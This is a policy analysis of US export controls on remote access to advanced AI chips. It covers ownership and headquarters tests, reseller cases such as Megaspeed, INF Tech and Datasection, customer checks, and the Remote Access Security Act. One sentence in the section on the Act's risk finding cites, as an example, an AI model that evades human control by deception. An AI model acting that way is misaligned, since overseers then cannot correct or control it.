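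Small state shareholdings can also carry large powers. In 2021 a fund backed by the Chinese state took 1 percent of ByteDance's main mainland subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. People often call such a stake a "golden share". That subsidiary is in China, so a headquarters test covers it regardless of the state's stake. If a lab in Singapore gave a Chinese state fund the same terms, the fund would appoint 33 percent of the board, which is enough to meet the 25 percent test but not the outbound rules' 50 percent threshold. Under the CFIUS standard, the result would depend on whether the fund also had vetoes, because one director could not outvote the other two.

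| Singapore company | Affiliates Rule | Outbound rules since 2025 | Commerce's 25 percent test | CFIUS standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 49 percent and appoints three of five directors | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A owns half and can block major decisions | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A Chinese state fund owns 1 percent and appoints one of three directors | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Depends on vetoes |

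The last column applies CFIUS's idea of control to Chinese shareholders. CFIUS itself looks for control by any foreign person.

### A firm that moves from Beijing to Singapore

The founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user), made the same kind of move as D's founders. According to Chambers, engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version. The founders set up a Singapore company around 2023 and released Manus in March 2025. Soon afterwards the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat.

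In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It moved 40 of its 120 employees and laid off the rest, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026), though press reports cited in the Chambers article said that most of the China-based staff moved. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon 2026) mentions two American policies that could have encouraged the move. The United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI firms, and the Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment. A Singapore company might also find it easier to get Nvidia's chips.

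Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and Manus resumed independent operations in August, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). If the remote access rule had existed throughout, Manus would have been a restricted renter while it was in Beijing and probably an unrestricted one after it moved. For a few months its ultimate parent would have been in California. A provider with a year-long contract could have had to reconsider Manus's status three times.

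Manus kept some ties to the mainland after the move. The Wire China found in January 2026 that a Chinese version of the company's earlier product was still running, and that its founder, Xiao Hong, was still the legal representative of a Beijing company. These ties would give a provider good reason to ask where Manus's executives make decisions, though they do not make Beijing its headquarters.

Executives might not be free to choose where they manage a company from. Gordon cites a *Financial Times* report that China barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. The *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If founders in that position ran their company from Beijing by video for a year, a test based on the place of management might treat it as Chinese again. BIS should decide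 whether an involuntary stay counts, because if it does, the Chinese government could change a company's status under American law by keeping its executives in China.

China blocked the deal even though the company had moved to Singapore. Its decision referred to the acquisition of the "Manus project", not of a Singapore company's shares. The Chambers article infers that the regulator based its decision on the technology and team's origins in Beijing, though the decision gave no reasons. The United States could adopt a similar test of origin, under which a lab that developed its technology in China would remain a restricted cloud customer after moving.

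An origin test would stop a lab from escaping the limit by renting an office in Singapore. It would also permanently restrict a lab that had cut every tie to China. That seems counterproductive, since American policy has given AI founders reasons to leave China and the United States presumably benefits when they do. Gordon expects some founders will now set up abroad from the start, and an origin test would not cover them.

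### What suppliers have to check

The remote access rule requires suppliers to check customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in" D:5 countries or Macau, but its license requirement depends on the location of headquarters.

On this wording, suppliers must check whether a customer is under Chinese control, but this duty doesn't change which customers are restricted. BIS describes the checks as "part of complying with" the new export control. It could have written Chinese control into the license requirement if it had meant every firm under such control to need a license. Its summary of the rule also attaches no consequence to finding a Chinese shareholder, whereas the Affiliates Rule requires a license when a listed owner's stake is unknown.

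The checks can still affect who gets to rent. A provider with a duty to check may ask about control when it otherwise might not have, and may learn that a customer's Singapore office is only a mailing address and that its executives work in Shenzhen. The provider then has "knowledge" of a restricted customer and needs a license.

BIS sets no minimum stake for these checks, so read literally, they extend to a Shanghai pension fund that owns 0.1 percent of a French company. They also cover individuals, so a provider has to look for a person in Beijing who owns a Singapore firm outright, even though that person may not count as a parent company. But "persons in" China does not include Chinese citizens living in Singapore, although the outbound rules do count them.

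The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that the Affiliates Rule requires. Evidence of control is even more private, since it is often found in contracts among shareholders. Some providers will probably refuse any large customer with Chinese investors, because losing one customer costs less than serving a restricted one by mistake. They would then turn away firms that the license requirement does not cover.

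### Where this leaves D

Investors in China own 40 percent of D, and A holds half of that stake. None of these investors is known to have the right to appoint directors or veto decisions. The founders run the company and came from China, so we assume that they are still Chinese citizens and own at least 10 percent.

| Standard | Is D covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | No | The only known listed owner, A, has 20 percent |
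| Outbound rules since 2025 | Yes | The founders' shares bring Chinese ownership to at least 50 percent |
| COINS Act | Probably not | Covered investors own 40 percent and do not appear to direct D |
| Commerce's 25 percent test | Yes | Investors in China own 40 percent |
| Energy's 25 percent test | No, unless governments hold enough of the 40 percent | Private stakes do not count |
| CFIUS standard, applied to Chinese citizens | Yes, if the founders have control | Citizenship counts wherever they live |
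| CFIUS standard, applied to persons in China | No | The investors there have no known special rights |
| Remote access rule | No, if the founders run D from Singapore | D has neither a headquarters nor a parent in China |

The COINS Act's result is less certain because its covered owners, as Pillsbury summarizes them, are mostly entities, governments and Communist Party leaders, so shares held by ordinary citizens may not count.

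Under the rule now in force, a data center in Japan may therefore rent D the several thousand chips without a license. The data center should first confirm that D's executives work in Singapore, and ask A and the other investors' representatives what rights they have. If it learned that A could appoint most of D's board, it would have to treat A as a possible ultimate parent, even though A owns only a fifth of the shares.

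## Resellers and the duty to find out who the user is

A data center that is unsure about D can question D directly, because D will use the chips itself. It can't do that with F, the Malaysian-owned reseller, because F signs the contract and pays the bills while C, the Beijing lab, runs its programs on the machines. A provider that looks only at the name on the contract will apply the law's definition of a restricted customer to the wrong company, however well that definition is written.

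### The companies between the chip and the user

An advanced chip can pass through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which builds them into racks and sells the racks to a cloud operator. The operator installs the racks in its own building or in space it leases from a data center owner. It then sells computing time to users or to a reseller.

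| Position | What it usually knows | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Who ordered the chips and where they are going | Tenants who arrive after delivery |
| Server maker | The buyer, the site and the size of the installation | Who uses the servers once they are running |
| Data center owner | Who leases the space and how much power the racks draw | Whose programs are running |
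| Cloud operator | The account holder, the payments and how hard the chips are working | Users behind a reseller, and the content of their work |
| Reseller | Its own customers and what they pay | Whether a customer is acting for someone else |
| End user | Its own identity and purpose | Sometimes, whose chips it is using |

One company can hold several of these positions. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, reports that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian affiliate of the Singapore company Megaspeed, imports its own servers and AI chips and uses them in data centers that it rents. The owner of such a data center is a landlord, and may know how much electricity its tenant uses but little about the tenant's customers.

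The reseller usually knows the most about the user, but it owns none of the chips that BIS controls.

### How far "to or for" extends

The remote access rule of November 2026 is worded to address this. As Morrison Foerster describe it, the license requirement covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a restricted customer. The word "to" covers C if C has its own account, and "for" also covers C if F holds the account and lets C use the chips. BIS's references to indirect access lead to the same result.

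The word "for" may cover more than reselling. If a Malaysian contractor trains a model to C's specifications and sends C the finished file, C's engineers never log in, but the contractor has plainly used the computing power for C. If a French company trains a model for its own business and later sells access to thousands of customers, a few of them Chinese, it has not trained the model for those few in any ordinary sense. A company that runs a chatbot mainly for one large Chinese client falls between these cases, and BIS will have to decide where the line is.

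BIS's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China also covers what a renter produces. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an applicant whose customer rents out computing power must verify that nobody will pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to users that BIS has not been told about or has not authorized. The customer may not "directly or indirectly" give a listed firm or a military user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions apply only to exporters seeking case-by-case review of a sale to China, so a Malaysian data center serving F does not have to meet them.

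### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, came to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of them to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation. Fudzilla dates that sale to mid-2024.

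INF Tech used the chips remotely while they stayed with the operator in Jakarta, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China. Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. Sellers did not need a license to send such chips to an Indonesian company, and BIS treated the rental as a service.

Inspur, the server company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent company. Nvidia still supplied Aivres, which is based in the United States. The Affiliates Rule would not have changed this, because it excludes US companies and a one-third stake is below its 50 percent ownership threshold.

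Better identity checks would have made little difference in this case. Fudzilla reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer, so both companies knew who the user would be. Under the November 2026 rule, a deal made with that knowledge would have needed a license first, because 2,300 Blackwell chips have nearly seven times the computing power that makes a rental significant.

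BIS claims that some earlier rentals were unlawful, which is disputed. The claim is stronger against Indosat than against an ordinary shared data center, because Indosat reportedly had its Chinese customer before it bought the chips.

### Tencent's capacity in Japan

A month later the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent, the Chinese games and social media company, was using Blackwell chips in Japan. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure the year before. The data center is near Osaka, according to Benzinga (2025).

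Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant share of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to a *Financial Times* passage quoted by Wccftech. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Asianet Newsable.

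The identification of Tencent therefore rests on unnamed sources. There is less doubt about the law at the time. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which relays a *Barron's* report, states that the rental did not violate the export ban.

If the reports are right, Datasection now needs a license to keep supplying Tencent after the 90 days that BIS allows for existing services. Even a tenth of Datasection's chips would be well above the threshold. Selling through a third party would not remove the license requirement, since the computing power is still "for" Tencent. Datasection would also struggle to claim that it had no reason to ask who the user was. According to Stocktwits, it announced that "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers" would use the chips, and several companies that fit that description are Chinese.

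### The suspicions about Megaspeed

Nobody has established what happened at Megaspeed. Some reports concern customers in China who allegedly used its chips remotely, which was lawful before November 2026 on the usual reading of the rules. Others concern chips allegedly diverted to places or buyers that required a license, which would have been a violation.

The allegation of remote use became public in October 2025, when the *New York Times* reported on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips. According to Cherney's Reuters summary of the report, the company had sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China. Tom's Hardware puts the value of the chips at $2 billion. In a letter that month, Republican Senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce secretary to act and called it a case of diversion "through a network of shell companies and subsidiaries".

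US authorities have not announced a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) says that it is leading a criminal investigation and refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Bot Mutiny found no report of charges as of late November. BIS listed the company because of a risk of diversion. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) goes further than these documents by saying that US authorities alleged that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

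The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The government said she had been one of the company's key controllers. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

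Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

### What an identity check involves

An identity check usually begins with a company register, which gives a company's legal name, registered address and directors, and often its shareholders. The provider then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. If another company holds the shares, the provider has to look up that company too, and so on until it reaches people. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer's shares, and one person with significant responsibility for running the company.

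Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia checked Megaspeed and concluded that it had no shareholders in China and was wholly owned and operated by a company based outside China. Former US officials told the *New York Times* that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should still have ruled out the sales. Nvidia could be right about the shareholders even if Megaspeed's statements about who controlled it were wrong. If Huang did control Megaspeed from Singapore, that alone would not have given it a Chinese headquarters or parent.

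Registered addresses are easy to check, but the results need careful interpretation. For *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, Liang (2026) visited the registered office of Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent company, and found another business there. That would be a good reason to ask more questions. However, Swiftdata moved its registration there only in April 2026, so a supplier checking in 2024 would have found an office building in another part of the city.

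Payments can reveal a backer that the share register does not show. Thairath, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed had little cash but imported equipment worth many thousands of times as much, without explaining where the money came from. A supplier that asks for the source of funds can find out whether a customer is spending its own money. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports a financial connection to Alibaba. If such a connection is a loan, none of the ownership percentages would count it, because a lender is not a shareholder.

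Suppliers also ask customers to certify facts in writing, such as where their headquarters are and whether they will resell the capacity. A customer may lie, but it has to give a definite answer, and a false one is useful evidence later. The January 2026 policy requires exporters to obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS.

After a rental starts, the operator can compare these answers with how the customer uses the chips. If a reseller described its customers as small Malaysian businesses, one user occupying 2,000 chips for six weeks is a warning sign. Connections from China are a weaker sign, since a French company's engineer may be working from Shanghai.

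### What a provider has to know

Whether a provider has broken the law depends on its "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, not on any one of these checks alone. The EAR allow investigators to infer awareness of a high probability from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them.

The test applies to each company separately. A server maker that sold racks to an operator in 2025 does not become liable because F rents them in 2027. The operator might become liable if it learns that C is behind F's order and then supplies the chips without a license.

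An operator can have this knowledge even if its compliance department does not, because under BIS's general guidance a firm can be liable for what one employee knows. If a salesman has met C's engineers, or a technician has answered their requests for help, the operator may not be able to rely on a contract that mentions only F. The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information.

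Under the same guidance, however, an exporter has no duty to verify a customer's statements if there are no red flags. This is hard to reconcile with the "robust due diligence" that BIS now expects from data centers. An operator that makes no checks, notices nothing suspicious and turns out to have been serving C has ignored BIS's instructions, but it may not have had the knowledge that triggers the license requirement. A large order from a reseller that will not name its customers should probably count as a red flag, which would remove most of this difficulty. BIS could settle the point by adding such orders to its published examples.

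F's position is less clear. F knows who C is, so BIS could argue that F is making the transfer and needs the license itself. That argument is harder to make because F never possesses the chips. If the operator did not know about C and F did not make a transfer, nobody in the chain may have broken this particular rule.

### The 2024 proposal to identify all foreign customers

Well before BIS limited remote access, researchers had suggested that governments require cloud providers to make these checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in October 2023, proposed a system modeled on banking, in which providers would identify customers that used very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would allow more precise controls than cutting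 off a whole country, and that a high threshold would exempt most customers. The following year, Heim and other colleagues argued that providers could also keep records, verify some facts about a customer's work and enforce rules by withdrawing access.

The US government was already working on a broader requirement to identify cloud users, for a different reason. In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report some foreign training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

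Under the proposal, every US provider of IaaS would have needed a written customer identification program. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses the customer connected from. Corporate customers would have had to identify their beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify their programs to Commerce every year.

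Under the proposal, a US provider would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programs, and to stop dealing with those that did not. Commerce could have demanded a reseller's program for inspection. A provider would also have had to report, generally within 15 days, when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks.

Commerce's proposal would have let it restrict particular foreign customers or countries involved in malicious cyber activity, but did not include a general ban on Chinese customers. The identity checks would have had no minimum size, so they would have covered even free trials. Providers would have had to collect some information from Americans too, because they cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking.

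Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost, the amount of personal data they would have to keep and the effect on sales abroad. Foreign customers could avoid the identity checks by choosing a foreign provider, and criminals could use stolen identities. Many in the industry preferred checks that varied with the risk. Commerce had offered to exempt providers that ran an approved program to deter abuse, but they would have had to build the program first.

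Comments on the proposed rule closed in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and the proposal still appears to be unadopted.

BIS has instead put customer checks into its chip controls. These checks apply to foreign operators such as Datasection and Indosat, which the 2024 proposal would not have covered. But American providers operating in the United States still have no general duty to identify their foreign customers.

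### Objections to customer checks, and the replies

The most serious objection is that a provider often cannot reliably find out who owns a company. Singapore companies keep a register of the people who control them, but the public cannot see it. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that gave the public access to member states' registers of beneficial owners, because it interfered too much with privacy. In March 2025 the US Treasury dropped its requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners, so a foreign data center has no federal record showing who owns G, the Delaware company.

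Providers can reply that they don't need a public register if the customer has to supply the documents. A company that wants chips worth tens of millions of dollars will usually produce a shareholders' agreement if it can't get them otherwise. Requiring documents works for honest customers and exposes careless ones, but it works much less well against someone prepared to lie, so these checks need to be backed by investigators. The Singapore police's warning to Huang suggests this limit, since police have far stronger powers to demand the truth than a cloud company does.

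Privacy was a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, which would have required logs of when and from where ordinary customers connected. It is a weaker objection to a duty limited to very large rentals, because hardly any private individuals rent hundreds of advanced chips. European and Chinese limits on sharing ownership data could still hinder compliance.

A size limit also addresses much of the concern about small providers. A provider whose chips total less than 12 million TPP cannot exceed the remote access threshold with any customer, unless it has linked its site to others. The duty is hardest to meet for companies just above that size, which may have a thousand chips, a dozen employees and no compliance lawyer. BIS could help them by publishing a standard questionnaire and stating that a provider may rely on the answers if nothing contradicts them.

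Resellers also have a commercial objection to giving the operator their customer lists, because the operator is a potential competitor and could offer those customers a lower price. BIS could instead let resellers disclose their large customers to an independent auditor or to BIS itself. The operator would then learn only whether it needed a license.

### How each definition treats F

| Definition of a restricted customer | Is F itself covered? | Is C's use through F covered? |
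|---|---|---|
| Named on the Entity List | No | No, because C is not listed |
| Owned 50 percent or more by listed firms | No | No, because C has no known listed owner |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | No | Yes, above the threshold |
| Chinese control, or 25 percent Chinese ownership | No | Yes, if the law covers indirect use |
| Any firm outside the United States | Yes | Yes, if the law covers indirect use |

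If F rented for A instead of C, the result of a name-only test would also depend on whether it covered indirect use. A rental law based only on the parties to a transaction, the approach BIS takes for shipments, might miss A because F signs the contract.

F passes all of its capacity to C, but an ordinary reseller has many customers. Suppose one rents 2,000 H100 chips in Japan, gives C 700 and divides the rest among Malaysian banks. C's share is about 11.1 million TPP, so if each customer is counted separately, the operator does not need a license. If C takes over another 100 chips from one of the banks, the operator does need one. The reseller's order stays the same size, so the operator will know about the switch only if the reseller has to report it.

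## Covering every renter outside the United States

A headquarters test is hard to apply to F, the Malaysian reseller, because the restricted customer, C, does not appear in the contract. If the law restricted every renter outside the United States, a data center would not need to find C, because F's own nationality would be enough to require a license.

One argument for a rule this broad is that firms can disguise their nationality, so a limit on only Chinese renters will miss some of them. If the limit applies to all foreign renters, a Chinese firm gains nothing by posing as a Malaysian one. BIS can exempt harmless customers afterwards. The rule also avoids singling out China, because it treats all countries alike.

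### What a disguise would still be worth

A firm willing to lie can hide its nationality fairly easily, even from a provider that asks for documents. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used chips in Jakarta, had little reason to hide from its suppliers before November 2026, but Chinese renters have more reason to do so now.

A universal rule removes the incentive for renters to hide their owners or headquarters only if BIS treats every foreign renter the same way. If BIS required a license for all of them but approved nearly all the French and Malaysian ones, C would still want to look Malaysian, and the official reviewing its application would have to ask the same questions about owners and headquarters that a provider asks today.

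Under the rule, BIS would ask those questions, and the customer could not start work until BIS was satisfied. BIS can also draw on intelligence reports and investigators. These are real advantages, but BIS could get them without covering every foreigner. It could require a license whenever a provider cannot establish who will use a large block of chips, much as the Affiliates Rule requires one when an exporter cannot determine a listed owner's stake.

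A Chinese firm could also pose as an American one by setting up a Delaware company, which is cheap to do. The EAR define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee, or any company that is not incorporated in the United States or organized to do business there. A limit on "foreign persons" therefore doesn't cover a Delaware company with a Shanghai parent.

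### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* (RASA) is the main proposal that would allow a universal rule. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports a vote of 369 to 22 after almost 14 minutes of debate, with all the noes from Republicans. Four senators had introduced a narrower bill of the same name, S. 3519, in December 2025.

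Both bills would add a definition of "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes the EAR, but the two definitions differ on nearly every point.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| From where | Anywhere except the item's own location | Outside the United States, and away from the item |
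| By what means | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| To what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Required finding | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The Commerce Control List is the part of the EAR that describes sensitive items by their technical characteristics. It includes advanced AI chips but not most ordinary goods and software.

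The House definition would cover even some people living in the United States. An Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa is a foreign person. If she logs in to her employer's computers in Virginia, she is accessing an item over a network from another location, which meets every part of the definition except the finding of risk. The Senate bill would exclude her both because she is in the United States and because she has no tie to the four countries.

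The House definition would also apply when no American company was involved, because US jurisdiction depends on the chips, not on who owns the data center. BIS could require the French owner of a data center in Marseille to get a license before renting an H100 to a firm in Paris.

In the Senate bill, a "foreign person of concern" includes a company that is located or headquartered in one of the four countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. This test resembles the one in the November 2026 remote access rule but covers fewer countries. Belarus is in Country Group D:5 but is not one of the four, so the Senate bill would give BIS no power over Belarusian renters that the November rule already restricts through chip controls.

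The Senate bill adds anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of" one of the four governments. That includes every company in China and even a tourist in Shanghai. It might also include Chinese citizens abroad, since China applies some of its laws to them wherever they live. This could affect D's founders, who moved to Singapore.

### The finding of serious risk

Neither bill would apply to an item until the Secretary of Commerce found that its use could pose a serious risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this requirement in the House bill as a sign that BIS might not regulate every cloud service. But the finding would be about how an item is used, regardless of who uses it. If the secretary determined that training AI models on H100s could pose a serious risk, the definition would be met for both E in France and C in Beijing.

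"Could pose" is an easy standard to meet, because almost any powerful computer could help someone do harm. The Senate's "has demonstrated" standard is much harder. Its examples include training an AI model that makes it substantially easier to acquire weapons of mass destruction, or one that evades human control by deception. On a literal reading, BIS would have to wait until someone had used the chips that way, and a new chip would have no record of such use. A finding about advanced AI chips as a class might solve this, though a cloud provider could challenge it.

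An earlier House bill, from 2024, combined parts of both. Its text, published by the U.S. Congress, applied to any foreign person but only to items on the Commerce Control List, and only if use of the items' functions "may pose" a serious risk. The House has since dropped the requirement that items be on the list.

### Power to restrict everyone, and a duty to do so

If the House bill passed, foreign entities would need a license for remote access to controlled items only after BIS made a finding and wrote a rule, which could cover one country, ten firms or everyone. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the President "shall control" under the 2018 law, but that phrase already applies to exports, most of which need no license. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) therefore overstates the bill's immediate effect when it describes it as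 prohibiting foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items without a license.

House members do not seem to have wanted a universal restriction. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), they spoke of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and unnamed "bad actors". Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the aim as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A French firm can buy the chips, so under his principle it could also rent them.

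Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries. That definition comes from the Senate bill and does not appear in the House bill he was about to vote on. His wording closely follows a December 2025 press release from the Office of Senator McCormick, the Senate bill's lead sponsor. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, also names only those four countries when it explains who might exploit the gap.

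There is still a reasonable case for giving BIS power over all foreign renters. BIS could then put conditions on resellers like F, which belongs to no country of concern. It could also respond without going back to Congress when a Chinese lab moved to a new country, and it could restrict rentals at American data centers, which its chip controls do not reach.

A later administration might use the power for other purposes. The US government has already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. In a dispute over tariffs, an administration would be tempted to use a power to cut off computing in Paris or Seoul, and allied customers would know it. The House bill requires the secretary to keep two committees informed about planned rules, but states that their approval is not needed. The Senate version offers more protection because it limits the countries covered and expires after ten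 years.

### From rented chips to software and chatbots

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out the choices for Congress in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Congress could cover only AI chips and computers, everything on the Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR. For services, it could cover only IaaS, add platform as a service (PaaS), or add both PaaS and software as a service. A PaaS provider manages the machines and supplies tools that customers use to build their own programs.

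| | Items | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Commerce Control List | IaaS |
| IAPS's recommendation | Commerce Control List | IaaS and PaaS |
| House bill | Everything subject to the EAR | Apparently all three |

IAPS considers the Senate bill too narrow because a customer like C could easily avoid a limit on IaaS by training a model on a managed platform instead of renting the underlying machines directly. IAPS would therefore count any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model, which seems sensible. The draft amendment changes only the definition of the service and leaves the Senate's "foreign person of concern" in place.

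The House bill includes software as a service, so it could give BIS authority over access to American AI models as well as chips. For example, someone in Lisbon who asks an American chatbot for a recipe is a foreign person using software over a network. BIS is unlikely to restrict that kind of use, but the definition would cover it once the secretary had made a finding about the model.

IAPS describes a case that suggests how a company might react to a control on all foreigners. In 2026 the Commerce secretary sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a license to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on BIS's military-intelligence controls, and IAPS finds it unclear whether these could lawfully cover use over the internet. Anthropic shut down access to the models anyway. A company that cannot quickly tell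 its permitted customers from the others is safest turning them all away, and customers exempted a month later will still have lost a month of access.

### Where the bill stands

RASA was not law in early December 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. Baker McKenzie thought the bill was not politically important enough to get time for a full Senate debate but might pass by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

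Supporters could also attach RASA to a larger bill. The House's annual defense bill now includes three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report of December 8. RASA is not among them. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, as the 2024 version of RASA did after passing the House.

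### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has already tried worldwide controls on chips. In the last week of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes global license requirements for advanced chips, new controls on the weights of some closed AI models, and several exceptions. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply.

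Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accepted security conditions. BIS would cover everyone first, then exempt the harmless through exceptions that divided the world into groups.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | France, Japan, Britain, South Korea | Largely free for firms based in the group |
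| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore | Licenses within a limit for each country, plus exceptions for small orders and approved data centers |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial for the most advanced chips |

Each country in the middle group had a limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, that didn't count toward its country's limit.

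The limits affected cloud users mostly by restricting the supply of chips near them. To get general approval for its foreign data centers, an American provider had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. A Polish hospital that had to keep its data in Poland would have had a limited stock to choose from, while a Polish AI lab could have rented chips in France or Virginia instead.

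The rule did not require a license for that rental itself. BIS controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a Polish lab that trained one in Virginia would generally have needed a license to export the weights to Poland. Few renters would have trained a model that large. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed, and training commonly achieves around 40 percent of that. At that rate, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a sixth of the limit. A French lab could have exported the weights of a model above the limit to France without a license, because France was one of the 18 partners.

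The rule therefore left most renters alone despite its broad form, but it still caused a diplomatic row. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO and the European Union, yet BIS had placed them below France and Germany. BIS dropped the rule two days before the main compliance date, saying that it burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster also cites protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

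This experience strongly suggests that exemptions are too important to settle later. To write them, BIS had to rank countries, and governments cared far more about their rank than about whether the rule formally covered every country. The exemptions also depended partly on where a firm or its ultimate parent was headquartered. A universal rule with such exemptions requires the same headquarters test as a rule aimed at China, applied to many more firms.

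China is also unlikely to accept a universal rule as neutral, because members of Congress have explained at length that China is the target. Equal treatment might matter more to Chinese-born founders in other countries, who would fill out the same application form as everyone else, though they would probably prefer not to have to apply.

### Licenses for five countries

BIS introduced a smaller geographic control in its November 2026 rule. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

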